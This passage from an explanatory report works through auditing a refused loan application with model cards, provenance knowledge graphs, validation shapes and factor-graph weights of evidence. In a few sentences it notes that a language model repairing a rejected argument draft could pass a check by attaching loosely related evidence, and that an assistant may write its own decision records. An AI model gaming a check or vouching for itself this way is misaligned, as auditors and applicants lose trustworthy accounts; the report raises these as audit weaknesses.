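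The comparison covers only the model. According to Zhao, an auditor testing whether a deployed agent is the one its operator documented would need, among other things, the versions of both the model and the controls around it. For A-17, those controls would be the lending policy and the clerk's screen. An auditor would also need evidence that version 4.1 produced the score, which no model card can provide.

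### Why a group error rate can't settle one case

The applicant is 27, so the reader might next look up the error rate for her age group. The test included 1,000 borrowers under 30. The table compares what they did with what the bank would have done at a threshold of 0.20.

| | Bank would accept | Bank would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Borrower defaulted | 60 | 90 | 150 |
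| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Several figures could appear on the card as "the error rate". The bank would have refused 170 of the 850 borrowers who repaid (20 per cent). It would have made the wrong choice for 230 of the 1,000 borrowers (23 per cent). Of the 260 people it would have refused, 170 repaid (65 per cent). The last figure is closest to the applicant's situation, because the bank has already refused her.

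It still isn't the probability that her refusal was a mistake, because the 260 include people who scored 0.21 and others who scored 0.70. She scored 0.25, and if the model's estimates are accurate, about three in four applicants with that score would repay. The bank refuses them all because it loses more on one unpaid loan than it earns in interest on several repaid ones. Even with accurate estimates, most applicants refused close to the threshold would therefore have repaid.

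A narrower group doesn't solve the problem. The applicant is also a woman with a stable job. Suppose the test data contain 40 women under 30 with stable jobs who repaid, and the bank would have refused four of them. That is 10 per cent, half the rate for everyone under 30, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 23 per cent. The narrowest group is the applicant alone, and nobody will know whether she would have repaid, because the bank didn't lend to her.

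The test also relied on the payment histories in the bank's files being correct, so even a low error rate for her group wouldn't show that the missed payment was hers.

Group rates are more useful for judging the bank's lending as a whole. An auditor who sees that the bank refuses reliable young borrowers twice as often as older ones has good reason to investigate, but doesn't know the cause. The model might have had too few young borrowers to learn from, or their short credit histories might make them harder to assess. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to establish a cause from such data. The researchers applied three methods for inferring causes to the same income dataset and got conflicting results about which routes to unequal outcomes existed. They propose "Causal Cards", which would record the assumptions behind any claim about why groups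 fare differently.

### Cards that a program can read

A person can read the card for version 4.1, but comparing thousands of cards requires software, and most cards are free text, which is hard for software to compare. In *Towards Standardised AI Documentation*, Donald, Iqbal and colleagues converted cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, into a knowledge graph. Their software sorts the text of each card into fixed fields and turns the fields into typed links, such as one from the language model RoBERTa to the collection of books in its training data.

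A user can then find every model trained on a particular dataset and check those models if the dataset turns out to have a fault. The software can also compare a card with others of its type and list the missing parts.

The software also looks for bias, but only by searching the cards for passages that mention it, such as discussions of gender or racial bias. When it finds one, it adds a "bias finding" to the graph. On 500 hand-labelled cards, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 85.3 per cent. The score measures how well the software finds discussions of bias, not how well it finds biased models. A developer who describes a model's weaknesses candidly is therefore more likely to receive a finding than one who writes nothing.

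The sample entry that Donald and colleagues print for RoBERTa shows how information can be misplaced or lost in the conversion. The licence field is empty because the licence is listed among the tags in another field, so a search by licence would miss this model. The version field is also empty. If the bank's graph lacked the version too, nobody could trace A-17's record to the right card.

Standard fields make it easy to compare training data and intended uses, and to see which sections are missing. Error rates are harder to compare because developers choose their own tests. If a rival lender's card reported that its model would refuse only 6 per cent of reliable borrowers, the model might be better than the bank's, or the rival might have used a threshold of 0.30 or an easier set of past loans. Someone reading a card based on NIST's template couldn't tell which, unless the rival chose to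 describe its test in enough detail. NIST's draft recommends that organisations publish a machine-readable version of their documentation, but its planned example is not ready.

Golpayegani (2025) proposes "AI Cards" in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin. Each card describes a particular use of AI and its risks, in one version for people and another for software. Golpayegani demonstrates the approach on a system for supervising online exams. A bank that used one credit model for both personal and home loans would fill in two AI Cards, because the uses and risks differ. AI Cards would cover some of what NIST's draft leaves out.

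Software could also check a card's limits before a model runs. *Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026), a proposal from the company Mondegreen.ai, describes an example card for diagnosing wind-turbine faults. The card becomes invalid if someone greased the bearing within the previous 48 hours, and the software then refers the case to a person. If the bank stored "not for home loans" as a condition like this, its system could stop a home-loan application before the model scored it. Ferreira has built only prototype cards.

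### How complete the cards are

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known count of model cards, examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. It found cards in 32,111 of them, or 43 per cent, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

Many of the cards contained little information about how well the model worked. The table shows the share of cards with each section filled in, for all 32,111 cards and for those of the 100 most downloaded models.

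| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the cards with test results usually gave only an overall figure, without the results by group that most distinguished Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. In the bank's case, such a card would include the 11 per cent figure but not the 20 per cent one.

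Donald and colleagues published even lower figures in August 2026. They classed 7.4 per cent of 5,000 Hugging Face model cards as complete. Six per cent of the cards covered limitations, and 1.6 per cent, or 79 cards, included an evaluation of bias. Comparing the two studies can't show that documentation got worse, because Liang and colleagues identified sections by keywords, whereas Donald and colleagues don't explain what they counted as complete. Both studies covered models shared on a public website, so they are weak evidence of how well banks document the models they use internally.

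### Outdated and self-reported cards

A complete card can still be out of date. The bank might retrain its model without updating the card, or keep the same model while the applicants change. If a recession begins, error rates measured on loans repaid in good years may no longer apply, even though the card still describes the original test accurately. Amironesei and Dunietz note that more thorough documentation is harder to keep current. Virginia ODGA requires staff to review a card every quarter and after any material change to the system.

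Automatic updates would help with facts that software can collect, such as the training date or test scores. Of the 639 environmental-impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 appeared to come from tools that write part of the card while building the model. Donald and colleagues describe Patra, a system that stores cards in a graph database and tracks how models develop from one another. If version 4.1 turned out to have a fault, such a system could identify the later versions derived from it. A person would still have to decide which loans the model is suitable for.

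Continuous updating complicates audits, because someone who investigates A-17 in 2028 needs the card as it stood on 14 September 2026, not the latest one. The default NIST profile requires a version number for the card itself, because an organisation may correct a card without changing the model. But the draft lets organisations decide whether to keep old versions. The bank should therefore keep every version, and A-17's record should cite the versions of both the card and the model.

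Developers usually write their own cards and choose their own tests, and neither fresh data nor automation changes that. Donald and colleagues suggest that developers omit information about bias because they haven't analysed it, aren't aware of it or don't want to disclose it. Readers can't tell from an empty field which reason applies.

A long card isn't good evidence of careful testing either. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models, so developers have some incentive to publish a card, whether or not they have tested the model thoroughly.

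Independent tests would give readers better grounds for trust. NIST's default profile has an optional field for evaluations by outside parties, including how much access they had to the model. The profile also recommends recording how the organisation checked the documentation for accuracy. For version 4.1, the most useful addition would be the test data, or access to them for an auditor, who could then recalculate the 20 per cent figure.

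## How does a knowledge graph record a decision?

A model card describes the model behind thousands of applications, but to trace application A-17 from the credit agency's file to the refusal, a reader needs to know how the items in the bank's records connect. A knowledge graph stores each connection as a *triple*, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "score of 0.25, wasGeneratedBy, scoring of A-17". When the object of one triple is the subject of another, a program can follow the link from one to the other. The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines this way of storing data.

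The W3C's PROV standard offers a common vocabulary for provenance, so that auditors don't have to learn a new set of relations at each bank. It has three kinds of node. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file, a score or a version of a model. An *activity* is something that happens over a period, such as the scoring of an application. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

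Four PROV relations are enough to record A-17: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, an entity *wasDerivedFrom* an earlier entity, and an activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent.

### A-17 as triples

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | wasDerivedFrom | Credit file F-802 |
| Scoring of A-17 | used | Missed payment |
| Scoring of A-17 | used | Debt ratio |
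| Scoring of A-17 | used | Stable job |
| Scoring of A-17 | used | Credit model 4.1 |
| Score of 0.25 | wasGeneratedBy | Scoring of A-17 |
| Rule check | used | Score of 0.25 |
| Rule check | used | Loan policy 7 |
| Refusal of A-17 | wasGeneratedBy | Rule check |
| Confirmation | used | Refusal of A-17 |
| Confirmation | wasAssociatedWith | Clerk's account |

The links lead from a result back to what produced it. The last triple names the clerk's account, not the clerk, because the log can't show who was using the account. A working version would need a unique identifier for every node. If the graph used the bare number 0.25 as a node, it would merge A-17's score with every other applicant's score of 0.25.

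The bank couldn't build this graph from its original five-line log, which lacks the information for six of the eleven triples.

### Querying the graph

A query describes a chain of links, and the database returns every set of nodes that matches it. To find the facts used in the refusal, a reader starts at the refusal and follows wasGeneratedBy to the rule check, which used policy 7 and the score of 0.25. The next link leads from the score to the scoring, which used model 4.1 and the three facts. Another link connects the missed payment to file F-802.

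An investigator would follow the links in the other direction. Suppose the credit agency confirms that F-802 belongs to another woman with the same name. The investigator looks for every fact that came from F-802, every activity that used one of those facts, and every decision that followed. The search might return three decisions: A-17, the bank's refusal of a credit card to the same applicant in June, and a car loan to the woman whose file it is. The bank has to reconsider A-17 and the credit card. It had the right file for the car loan, but the search returns that decision too because the triples don't record whose file F-802 was.

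The faulty data feed that attached strangers' missed payments to forty applications would be harder to trace. The payments came from different files, so no single file connects them. The graph would need a node for the import that matched payments to applicants, with a wasGeneratedBy link from each match to that node.

Chethan (2026), of Siemens, built a prototype for this kind of search, described in *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs*. It combines simulated data from eleven industrial systems. One query checks whether anyone based a decision on data that later proved invalid, and another reconstructs the evidence available when a decision was made. To make this reconstruction possible, the database keeps two sets of dates for each item: when it was true in the world, and when the database contained it. If the agency corrects F-802 on 21 September, a reader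 can still see the version that the bank had on 14 September.

The prototype has four functions (provenance, validity checks, dated versions and decision records) and six test queries, one for each pair of functions. When Chethan deleted the data behind any one function, three of the six queries failed. This result was almost certain because each function belongs to three of the six pairs, so it gives little support to Chethan's conclusion that the four functions matter equally. The test does show that such queries can run quickly, in 12 to 45 milliseconds on a graph of several thousand triples.

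The prototype also shows how a term from a shared vocabulary can be used in a nonstandard way. Chethan uses wasDerivedFrom to link data to the import process that brought them in, whereas PROV defines it as a link between two entities. An auditor relying on PROV's definition would expect the link to lead to a source file, but it leads to a process.

### Finding missing links

A missing link in a graph can mean that something didn't happen or that nobody recorded it. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), another W3C standard, lets an organisation specify which links a graph must contain. A SHACL rule, called a *shape*, might require every scoring to be linked to one model with a version number. If the graph of A-17 lacked the triple for model 4.1, the checking program would flag the scoring node and report that its model was missing.

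In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, Sharma and Kunkel (2026) describe a program that turns regulatory duties into shapes. A person first writes each duty in a structured form and approves it, so the program doesn't interpret the law. They tested the method in 24 runs on handmade example graphs for a system that divides computing time among research groups. A decision with no link to a model failed the accountability rules but passed the fairness rules, which don't require that link. A decision without an explanation failed their rules for the EU but passed those for the United States and China.

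Shapes can also include calculations. One divides the difference between two groups' computing hours by the larger amount. If one group gets 100 hours and the other 70, the result is 0.30, which fails if the limit is 0.20. The checks typically took 15 to 62 milliseconds, so a bank could run similar ones before sending a refusal letter.

Like the schema validation that Brandes tested, a shape doesn't check whether an entry is true. The graph would pass if it linked A-17 to version 4.0 by mistake. It would also pass if the bank had left out a fourth fact, such as the loan the applicant repaid early, because no rule sets the number of facts. Sharma and Kunkel warn of another failure that is easy to miss. If a shape applies to nodes of the type "Decision" and the bank labels its nodes "Refusal", the program finds nothing to check and reports no violations.

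### From data flows to explanations

Using provenance to hold organisations to account for automated decisions predates the current agents. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed recording the whole chain of inputs to a decision and its effects. They argued that research on accountability mostly concerned the algorithm, while data increasingly passed through systems belonging to several organisations. An organisation usually cannot track data after they leave its own systems.

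In A-17, for example, the agency might have made the mistaken match before it sent the file, and the bank's graph goes back no further than F-802. Another lender could also learn of the refusal and treat it as a bad sign. Tracing the whole chain would require the agency and both lenders to keep compatible records and let someone connect them.

*A Semantic Framework to Support AI System Accountability and Audit*, by Naja, Markovic and colleagues, added a way to plan such records in advance. It presents two *ontologies*, formal vocabularies that define the kinds of things in a graph and the relations between them. The System Accountability Ontology (SAO) links an accountability plan of what people should document to a PROV trace of what they did document. The RAInS ontology (Realising Accountable Intelligent Systems) extends SAO with terms for designing an AI system, including datasets, models,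 known risks and human approvals.

A plan for the bank's credit system could require a document that justifies the 0.20 threshold and names the person who approved it. If no such document exists, the gap between the plan and the trace is visible before anyone complains. Naja and colleagues derived their requirements from published guidance and a proposal for an image classifier to replace one of the two radiologists who read each breast scan in Scotland. RAInS covers only the design stage, so it would help explain where the threshold came from but not what happened to A-17.

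In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) used provenance to write explanations for the people affected by a decision. An organisation first decides which explanations the law and its own business require. Its engineers then convert the application's logs into a provenance graph, write queries for the relevant facts, and insert the results into prepared sentences. A sentence for A-17 might read, "We used a record of a missed payment, which we received from a credit agency on 14 September."

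Huynh and colleagues chose not to use generative AI to write the explanations because it can produce false statements and the explanations have legal consequences. They developed one example, a refused credit card application, with a credit rating agency and another, the allocation of school places, with a local education authority. Each sentence in the explanations took as little as two hours to develop. They measured the effort of building the explanations but did not test whether applicants understood them or could use them to contest a decision.

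Evidence from real use is still scarce. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical methods for monitoring and auditing AI. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic conditions. The tools also rarely connected what a system did to the people accountable for it.

The newer systems differ in how they create links. Some apply rules to the facts in a graph and record each rule as it runs. Others give the facts to a neural model, whose calculation is not recorded in the graph. In a third group, a language model writes some of the links. How a link was made determines how much it can prove, and graphs made in different ways can look the same on screen.

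### When rules make the decision

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes a program that applies explicit rules to a patient's data and a graph of medical knowledge. Under one rule, the program recommends a test if an important finding for a disease is missing and the program's policy lists a test for it. For example, the program can recommend a test for a dengue protein if the patient's record contains no result for it. The program records each step in a trace, with the facts, the rule, the conclusion and a reason.

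The trace therefore describes part of the computation that produced the recommendation. Das and colleagues call their traces "partial execution records" because some steps list at most eight findings and one step omits a condition that the program tested. The disease scores come from an earlier program, and the new one doesn't recalculate or explain them.

Das and colleagues checked 33,867 traces, three for each of 11,289 patients. Several checks had a 100 per cent pass rate, but these tested the form of the records.

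| Check | Passed | Meaning of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge has a source | 1,715,928 of 1,715,928 | The reference leads to a source in the software package |
| Scores match the earlier program's | 203,202 of 203,202 | The program copied the numbers correctly |
| Facts and report are present | 33,867 of 33,867 | Neither field is empty |
| Labels for missing data agree | 1,703,811 of 1,715,928 | Two parts of the system agree on whether a finding was available |

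Das and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't establish whether the software represents medical knowledge correctly or improves treatment. A program that recommended rest for a patient who needed hospital care could pass all of them. The two clinicians on the team reviewed only the recommendation policy.

In a separate test, the researchers planted one fault in each of 450 copies of traces, such as an invented rule number or a false fact about the patient. Their validator found all 450 and accepted the 90 unaltered originals. The test covered only the five types of fault they chose, so it doesn't show how the validator would handle others.

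Another of their experiments provides better evidence that the trace reflects the decision. The program distinguishes findings that were never measured from findings that were measured but are only partly represented in the data. The researchers removed this distinction, along with a similar one for findings that didn't match the disease, and left the disease scores and policy unchanged. The recommendations changed in 20 of 90 traces. In ten dengue cases, the program advised fluids and rest instead of urgent review because it now treated a sign of thickened blood as missing. Rerunning the rules on the saved facts reproduced every change, so the recommendations depended on the recorded facts in the way the rules specify.

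The rule check in A-17 works the same way. A graph that records the score, the policy and the rule contains the whole computation for that step.

### When the graph supplies facts to a model

The three "used" links from the scoring show that the bank's system gave the model a missed payment, a debt ratio and a stable job, but the graph doesn't record how the model calculated the score. If version 4.1 would have returned 0.25 whether or not the applicant had a stable job, the triple "scoring of A-17, used, stable job" would still be true. If the bank instead wrote "score of 0.25, wasDerivedFrom, stable job", it would be claiming an influence that its log doesn't establish.

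The links can still help a reader rule out inputs. If the record is complete and has no link to the applicant's ethnicity, the model didn't receive that information. It might have received a substitute, such as her postcode, which the reader could look for among the inputs.

Companies that sell graph software sometimes claim more. Neo4j, for example, says its "context graphs" capture the reasoning behind a decision as well as the action. In its demonstration, a language-model assistant evaluates a request to raise a customer's credit limit by $25,000. It searches the graph for her accounts, earlier decisions about her, similar cases and the bank's policies, then recommends refusing the request or referring it to a senior reviewer. The screen shows 31 nodes and 30 links.

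The assistant lists four reasons: an earlier fraud alert, several rejections by the compliance department, a high-risk account, and an employer that it associates with a high-risk country. The graph shows that the assistant retrieved this information, but not which parts of it affected the recommendation. The bank could probably defend a recommendation that depended on the fraud alert, but it might face a discrimination claim if the recommendation depended on the employer's location in Yemen. To find out which facts affected the recommendation, someone would have to remove each one in turn and run the assistant again, and Neo4j reports no such test.

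Neo4j's claim is more reasonable for decisions made by people and rules. If a manager overrides a policy and writes down why, the graph can preserve that justification and connect it to later cases. But the software offers links with names such as "CAUSED" and "INFLUENCED", and a link's name doesn't show that anyone tested for a cause. One of the assistant's tools creates decision records, so the stated reasons in the graph may come from the model that an auditor wants to check.

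### When a model writes the graph

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to turn an agent's log into a graph. Ordinary software first copies the messages, commands and results. The model then groups them into nodes, each for a single action or object such as a command or a file, and groups the nodes into stages of work such as planning or checking. It connects the nodes with six relations: frames, uses, produces, informs, checked_by and supports. A reviewer can trace the agent's final claim back to the files and tests behind it.

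Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two tasks, analysing air-quality data and adding to a programming library. In the programming task, the agent's first version passed its tests. The agent then looked into how the library handled missing data, added a safeguard and ran another test. The finished code showed none of this history, but the graph recorded each stage separately, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour. The two examples show how a reviewer might use the graph, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many of the links were correct or whether reviewers found more mistakes with it.

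The LEDGER paper acknowledges that the model's choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". Nobody has yet checked whether the model would draw the same graph twice from the same log. A "supports" link in LEDGER is one model's interpretation of another's work, so the interface gives reviewers access to the original records.

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to build the graph while it works. Each node holds either data or a claim in ordinary language. When the model runs code, the software automatically records which values were calculated from which others. The model adds the remaining links itself, either from a value to a claim about that value or from several claims to a conclusion, with a reason.

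Training rewarded the model for code that ran and for good final answers, and a second model judged whether each conclusion followed from its premises. On four sets of data-analysis tasks, the trained model scored 73.7 overall, about the same as Claude 4.5 Opus with a standard agent setup (73.2). VeriGraph had a clearer lead on the "Grounding Rate", the share of claims in an answer that a reader can recover from the evidence the system provides, with 87.6 per cent against 78.5 per cent for the next best system.

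An answer can be poor even when its claims are well grounded. When Jin and colleagues left out training on complete tasks, the model learned to attach claims to evidence but not to solve the problem, so its Grounding Rate rose to 95 per cent while its overall score fell to 37.8.

A claim can also misdescribe the value it is attached to. Suppose an agent at the bank calculates that debt payments take up 60 per cent of the applicant's income, and attaches the claim "her debts are low" to that figure. VeriGraph would accept the link, because it checks only that the value exists. But a reviewer can follow the link to the figure, where the mistake is obvious.

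Moghaddam (2026) proposes stricter entry rules in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*. A language model drafts an argument for a decision as a graph with six kinds of node: claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainties. Links connect the main claim to smaller claims and to the evidence for them. A separate program then applies five tests:

- Every claim has evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that needs a person's approval.
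- The evidence comes from an authorised source.
- The argument includes every step that the policy requires.
- No claims directly contradict each other.
- Every part written by AI has a record of the model, the instructions, the retrieved material and any human edits.

If the draft fails, the program reports the problem and the model or a person tries again. The design requires every claim in the record to link to evidence or be labelled an assumption, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the claim. "The applicant missed a payment", with a link to file F-802, would pass all five tests even if the file belonged to someone else. A model repairing a rejected draft could also pass the first test by attaching a loosely related document. Moghaddam illustrates the design with worked examples but has not tested it in an experiment.

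The fifth test would be useful for any of these graphs. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that future versions of LEDGER show how each link came about. Software can write all eleven triples for A-17 directly from the bank's systems. If a language model later adds "missed payment, supports, refusal of A-17", the bank should store that triple with the model's name and version, so that an auditor doesn't mistake the model's interpretation for a logged event.

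## How can a factor graph show which inputs led to a conclusion?

The triples for A-17 don't record how three facts became a score of 0.25. A factor graph can show this if the bank's system calculates the score the way the graph describes. We assume for now that it does.

### Variables and factors

In a factor graph, a *variable node* stands for something that can take different values, such as whether a borrower defaults, and a *factor node* stands for a table of numbers that relates the variables linked to it. To find the joint probability of one combination of values, a program looks up that combination in every factor and multiplies the entries:

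P(default, payment, debt, job) = prior × payment factor × debt factor × job factor

The *prior* is the chance of default before the bank looks at the applicant's facts. Each other factor links default to one fact. The table gives the entries that apply to A-17, with invented figures.

| Factor | If the borrower defaults | If the borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Missed payment | 0.60 | 0.20 |
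| High debt ratio | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Stable job | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The second row means that 60 per cent of defaulters had missed a payment before, compared with 20 per cent of those who repaid. Multiplying down the columns gives 0.012 for default and 0.036 for repayment. The probability of default is therefore 0.012 out of 0.048, or 0.25, and the bank refuses the application because this is above 0.20.

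People also use "factor graph" loosely for any diagram with arrows from contributing factors to an outcome. A bank could draw one for A-17 with "missed payment" in a large box and "stable job" in a small one. Such a drawing includes no calculation, so nobody can use it to recompute the 0.25 or work out what the score would have been without the missed payment.

### Passing messages through the graph

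Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations to add up, and *message passing* avoids listing them all. IEEE's *Sum product algorithm* credits Kschischang, Frey and Loeliger with formalising the method in 2001. A message is a short list of numbers, one for each value of a variable, that summarises everything on the far side of a link. To calculate a factor's message to one variable, the program multiplies the factor's table by the messages from its other variables, then adds up the results over those variables' possible values.

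For A-17, the messages about default are the rows of the table. The method does more when a variable lies between the evidence and the conclusion. The bank matched the credit file to the applicant by name only. Suppose the agency holds files on two women with that name, and the bank can't tell whose file it received. The graph then needs a variable for the applicant's own payment record, with a factor linking it to the file.

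The file shows the applicant's own record if it is hers, but if it is the other woman's, it shows a missed payment with probability 0.24, the rate among all borrowers in this example. The file would show a missed payment with probability 0.62 if the applicant had missed one (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24), and 0.12 if she hadn't (0.5 × 0.24). These two numbers are the first message. The payment factor converts them into a second message, about default, whose values are 0.42 if she would default (0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.12) and 0.22 if she would repay (0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.12).

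Replacing 0.60 and 0.20 with 0.42 and 0.22 lowers the score to 0.175, so the bank lends. A system that stores the match as a plain fact can't account for doubt about whether the match is correct.

The calculation is exact because the graph is a *tree*, meaning that no chain of links leads back to its starting point. If the bank added a variable for illness, which can cause both missed payments and debt, and linked it to both factors, a path would run from default through the payment factor to illness, and back through the debt factor. The missed payment would make illness more likely, which would change the message from the debt factor, so the program could count the same missed payment more than once. If it counted the payment a second time at full strength, the score would be 0.50 instead of 0.25.

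Programs often use message passing on such graphs anyway, as an approximation. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, note that the repeated messages may never settle on an answer. The bank could instead remove the loop by merging the two factors into one table that covers both missed payments and debt. This makes the answer exact, but merged tables grow quickly. A table linking twenty yes-or-no facts to default would need more than two million entries.

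### Odds and weights of evidence

The same calculation is easier to read in *odds*, the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A prior of 0.10 gives odds of 1/9. Each fact multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the fact's frequency among defaulters divided by its frequency among people who repay. For the missed payment, that is 0.60 divided by 0.20, or 3.

1/9 × 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 1/3

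Odds of 1/3 are a probability of 0.25. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds:

−3.170 + 1.585 + 1 − 1 = −1.585

In his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of the ratio the *weight of evidence*. Adding the weights to the starting log-odds gives the final log-odds. Good learned the method from Alan Turing, who used it to break German naval ciphers in the Second World War.

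To see what each fact contributed, the bank can leave it out and calculate the score again.

| Fact left out | Its ratio | Its weight in bits | Score without it | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | +1.585 | 0.10 | Approve |
| High debt ratio | 2 | +1 | 0.143 | Approve |
| Stable job | 1/2 | −1 | 0.40 | Refuse |

The bank would have approved the loan if it had known about only one of the two bad signs, the missed payment or the applicant's debts. A letter that gave only the missed payment as the reason would therefore leave out something she could use.

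Changes in probability are a poor way to divide responsibility among the facts, because they don't add up to the total change. Leaving out the missed payment lowers the chance of default by 0.15, leaving out the debt ratio lowers it by 0.107, and leaving out the job raises it by 0.15. By this measure the three facts contribute a net increase of 0.107, but together they raised the chance of default by 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.25. The weights in bits add up exactly. Good gives a related reason to prefer them. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to certainty are equal differences in probability, but the second requires evidence of a quite different order.

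Correcting a fact and leaving it out can give different scores. If the missed payment belongs to someone else and the applicant's own record is clean, the bank has a new fact in her favour. A clean record is half as common among defaulters (0.40) as among people who repay (0.80), so its ratio is 1/2. The corrected score is 0.053, well below the 0.10 that comes from ignoring the payment file. An explanation that reports only the 0.10 understates how much the mistaken match raised her score.

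The weights also show how narrow the decision was. The threshold of 0.20 is odds of 1/4, or −2 bits, and A-17 crossed it by only 0.415 bits. If the ratio for the missed payment had been below 2.25 instead of 3, the bank would have lent. Good also reports that a smaller unit, the deciban, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. The margin in A-17 is 1.25 decibans.

Nobody knows such ratios exactly. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) proposes treating each weight as a bell curve instead of a single value. If the three weights in A-17 are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, their total has a standard deviation of about 0.52 bits. The correct score then has roughly a one in five chance of being below the threshold. The 90 per cent range for the score is about 0.16 to 0.38, close to the 0.15 to 0.35 in the decision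 record.

### The same facts with a different result

Multiplying 3 by 2 assumes that the two bad signs are independent among people who will default and among people who will repay. In each group, those who missed a payment would have to be no more likely than the others to have high debts. In practice, one event, such as an illness, could easily cause both signs, and the bank would then count that event twice.

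Suppose that 40 per cent of defaulters and 15 per cent of those who repaid had both signs. The separate rates haven't changed, so the missed payment alone still has a ratio of 3 and the debt ratio alone still has a ratio of 2. The joint ratio is now 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, instead of the 6 used in the first version. The odds become 1/9 × 2.67 × 1/2, or 0.148, a probability of 0.129, so the bank approves the application on the same three facts.

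Once the bank knows about the missed payment, the high debt ratio counts very slightly in the applicant's favour, so the two bad signs together now count for less than the missed payment alone. This is because, among people who repaid, 20 per cent had missed a payment and 15 per cent had both missed a payment and had high debts, so three in four of those who missed a payment had high debts. Among defaulters, the figures were 60 and 40 per cent, or two in three.

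Good's general rule for such cases is that the weight of two pieces of evidence is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. Repeating a piece of evidence therefore adds nothing. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) extends the rule to any number of facts by conditioning each on those before it.

The order in which the two facts are considered changes their shares but not the total of 1.415 bits. If the missed payment comes first, it gets +1.585 bits and the debt ratio gets −0.170. If the debt ratio comes first, it gets +1 bit and the missed payment gets +0.415. The sentence "your debts counted against you" is therefore true in one order and false in the other, so the bank would be more honest to report the two facts together. Shapley values, a common kind of importance score, instead average the shares over all the orders.

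The stable job is also more important in the second version. Without it, the score is 0.229 and the bank refuses. In the first version, the bank refused with or without the job.

### What the bank has to keep

Even a complete event log of the three facts would be the same in both versions, so a reader who had only the facts couldn't tell whether 0.25 or 0.129 was the right result of the calculation. The audit record of A-17 therefore has to contain the factors as well as the inputs, and show which facts share a factor.

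The record also has to include the source of the factors. Without it, a reader can recalculate the score but can't judge whether the factors are sound. Suppose the bank estimated its ratios from the 80,000 earlier loans on the model card, of which 8,000 ended in default. If the two signs were independent, 2,400 of the defaulters and 3,600 of the 72,000 other borrowers should have had both. An auditor who instead counted 3,200 and 10,800 would know that the bank was wrong to use the version that treats the signs as independent.

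The prior needs a source too. Good points out that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is much smaller if they are treated as a random person from anywhere in the world than as a resident of the town where the crime happened. The bank also has to choose which group to base its prior on. In the card's test data, 15 per cent of borrowers under 30 defaulted. Starting from 0.15 instead of 0.10 would give the 27-year-old applicant a score of 0.346 with the same three ratios.

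A prior can also already reflect evidence that the bank then counts again. Good gives the example of a juror who counts the police's suspicion against the accused, and then also counts the evidence that made them suspect him. If the bank took its prior of 0.10 from a pool of applicants already selected for missed payments, multiplying by 3 would count the missed payments twice.

These numbers do not justify the threshold. Good insists that weights of evidence should depend only on probabilities, but the choice of an action also depends on the value of each outcome.

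### Putting the graph into words

Few applicants will want to read a table of ratios. The simplest alternative is a list of reasons for and against the conclusion. *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* describes GLADYS, a 1984 system for diagnosing stomach complaints, which showed users a table of the findings that supported its conclusion and those that conflicted with it. A similar table for A-17 would have the missed payment and debts on one side and the job on the other.

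The weights suit such a list. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes using weight of evidence to explain machine-learning predictions. It cites psychological research in which people's stated confidence was proportional to log-odds and their answers were less biased in log-odds than on an ordinary scale. This research gives some reason to think people can use the weights, though it didn't test loan applicants.

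A list works less well when the evidence affects the conclusion through other variables. This is common in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. A factor graph can represent any such network, with one factor for each table. Researchers have tried to describe these networks in words since at least 1989, according to *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025).

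*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) describes a way to turn the routes through a network into separate arguments. Sevilla and colleagues later developed these into *factor arguments*, which are parts of the factor graph that lead from one or more pieces of evidence to the conclusion. Their program finds the possible routes, calculates how much each changes the odds, and presents the strongest first.

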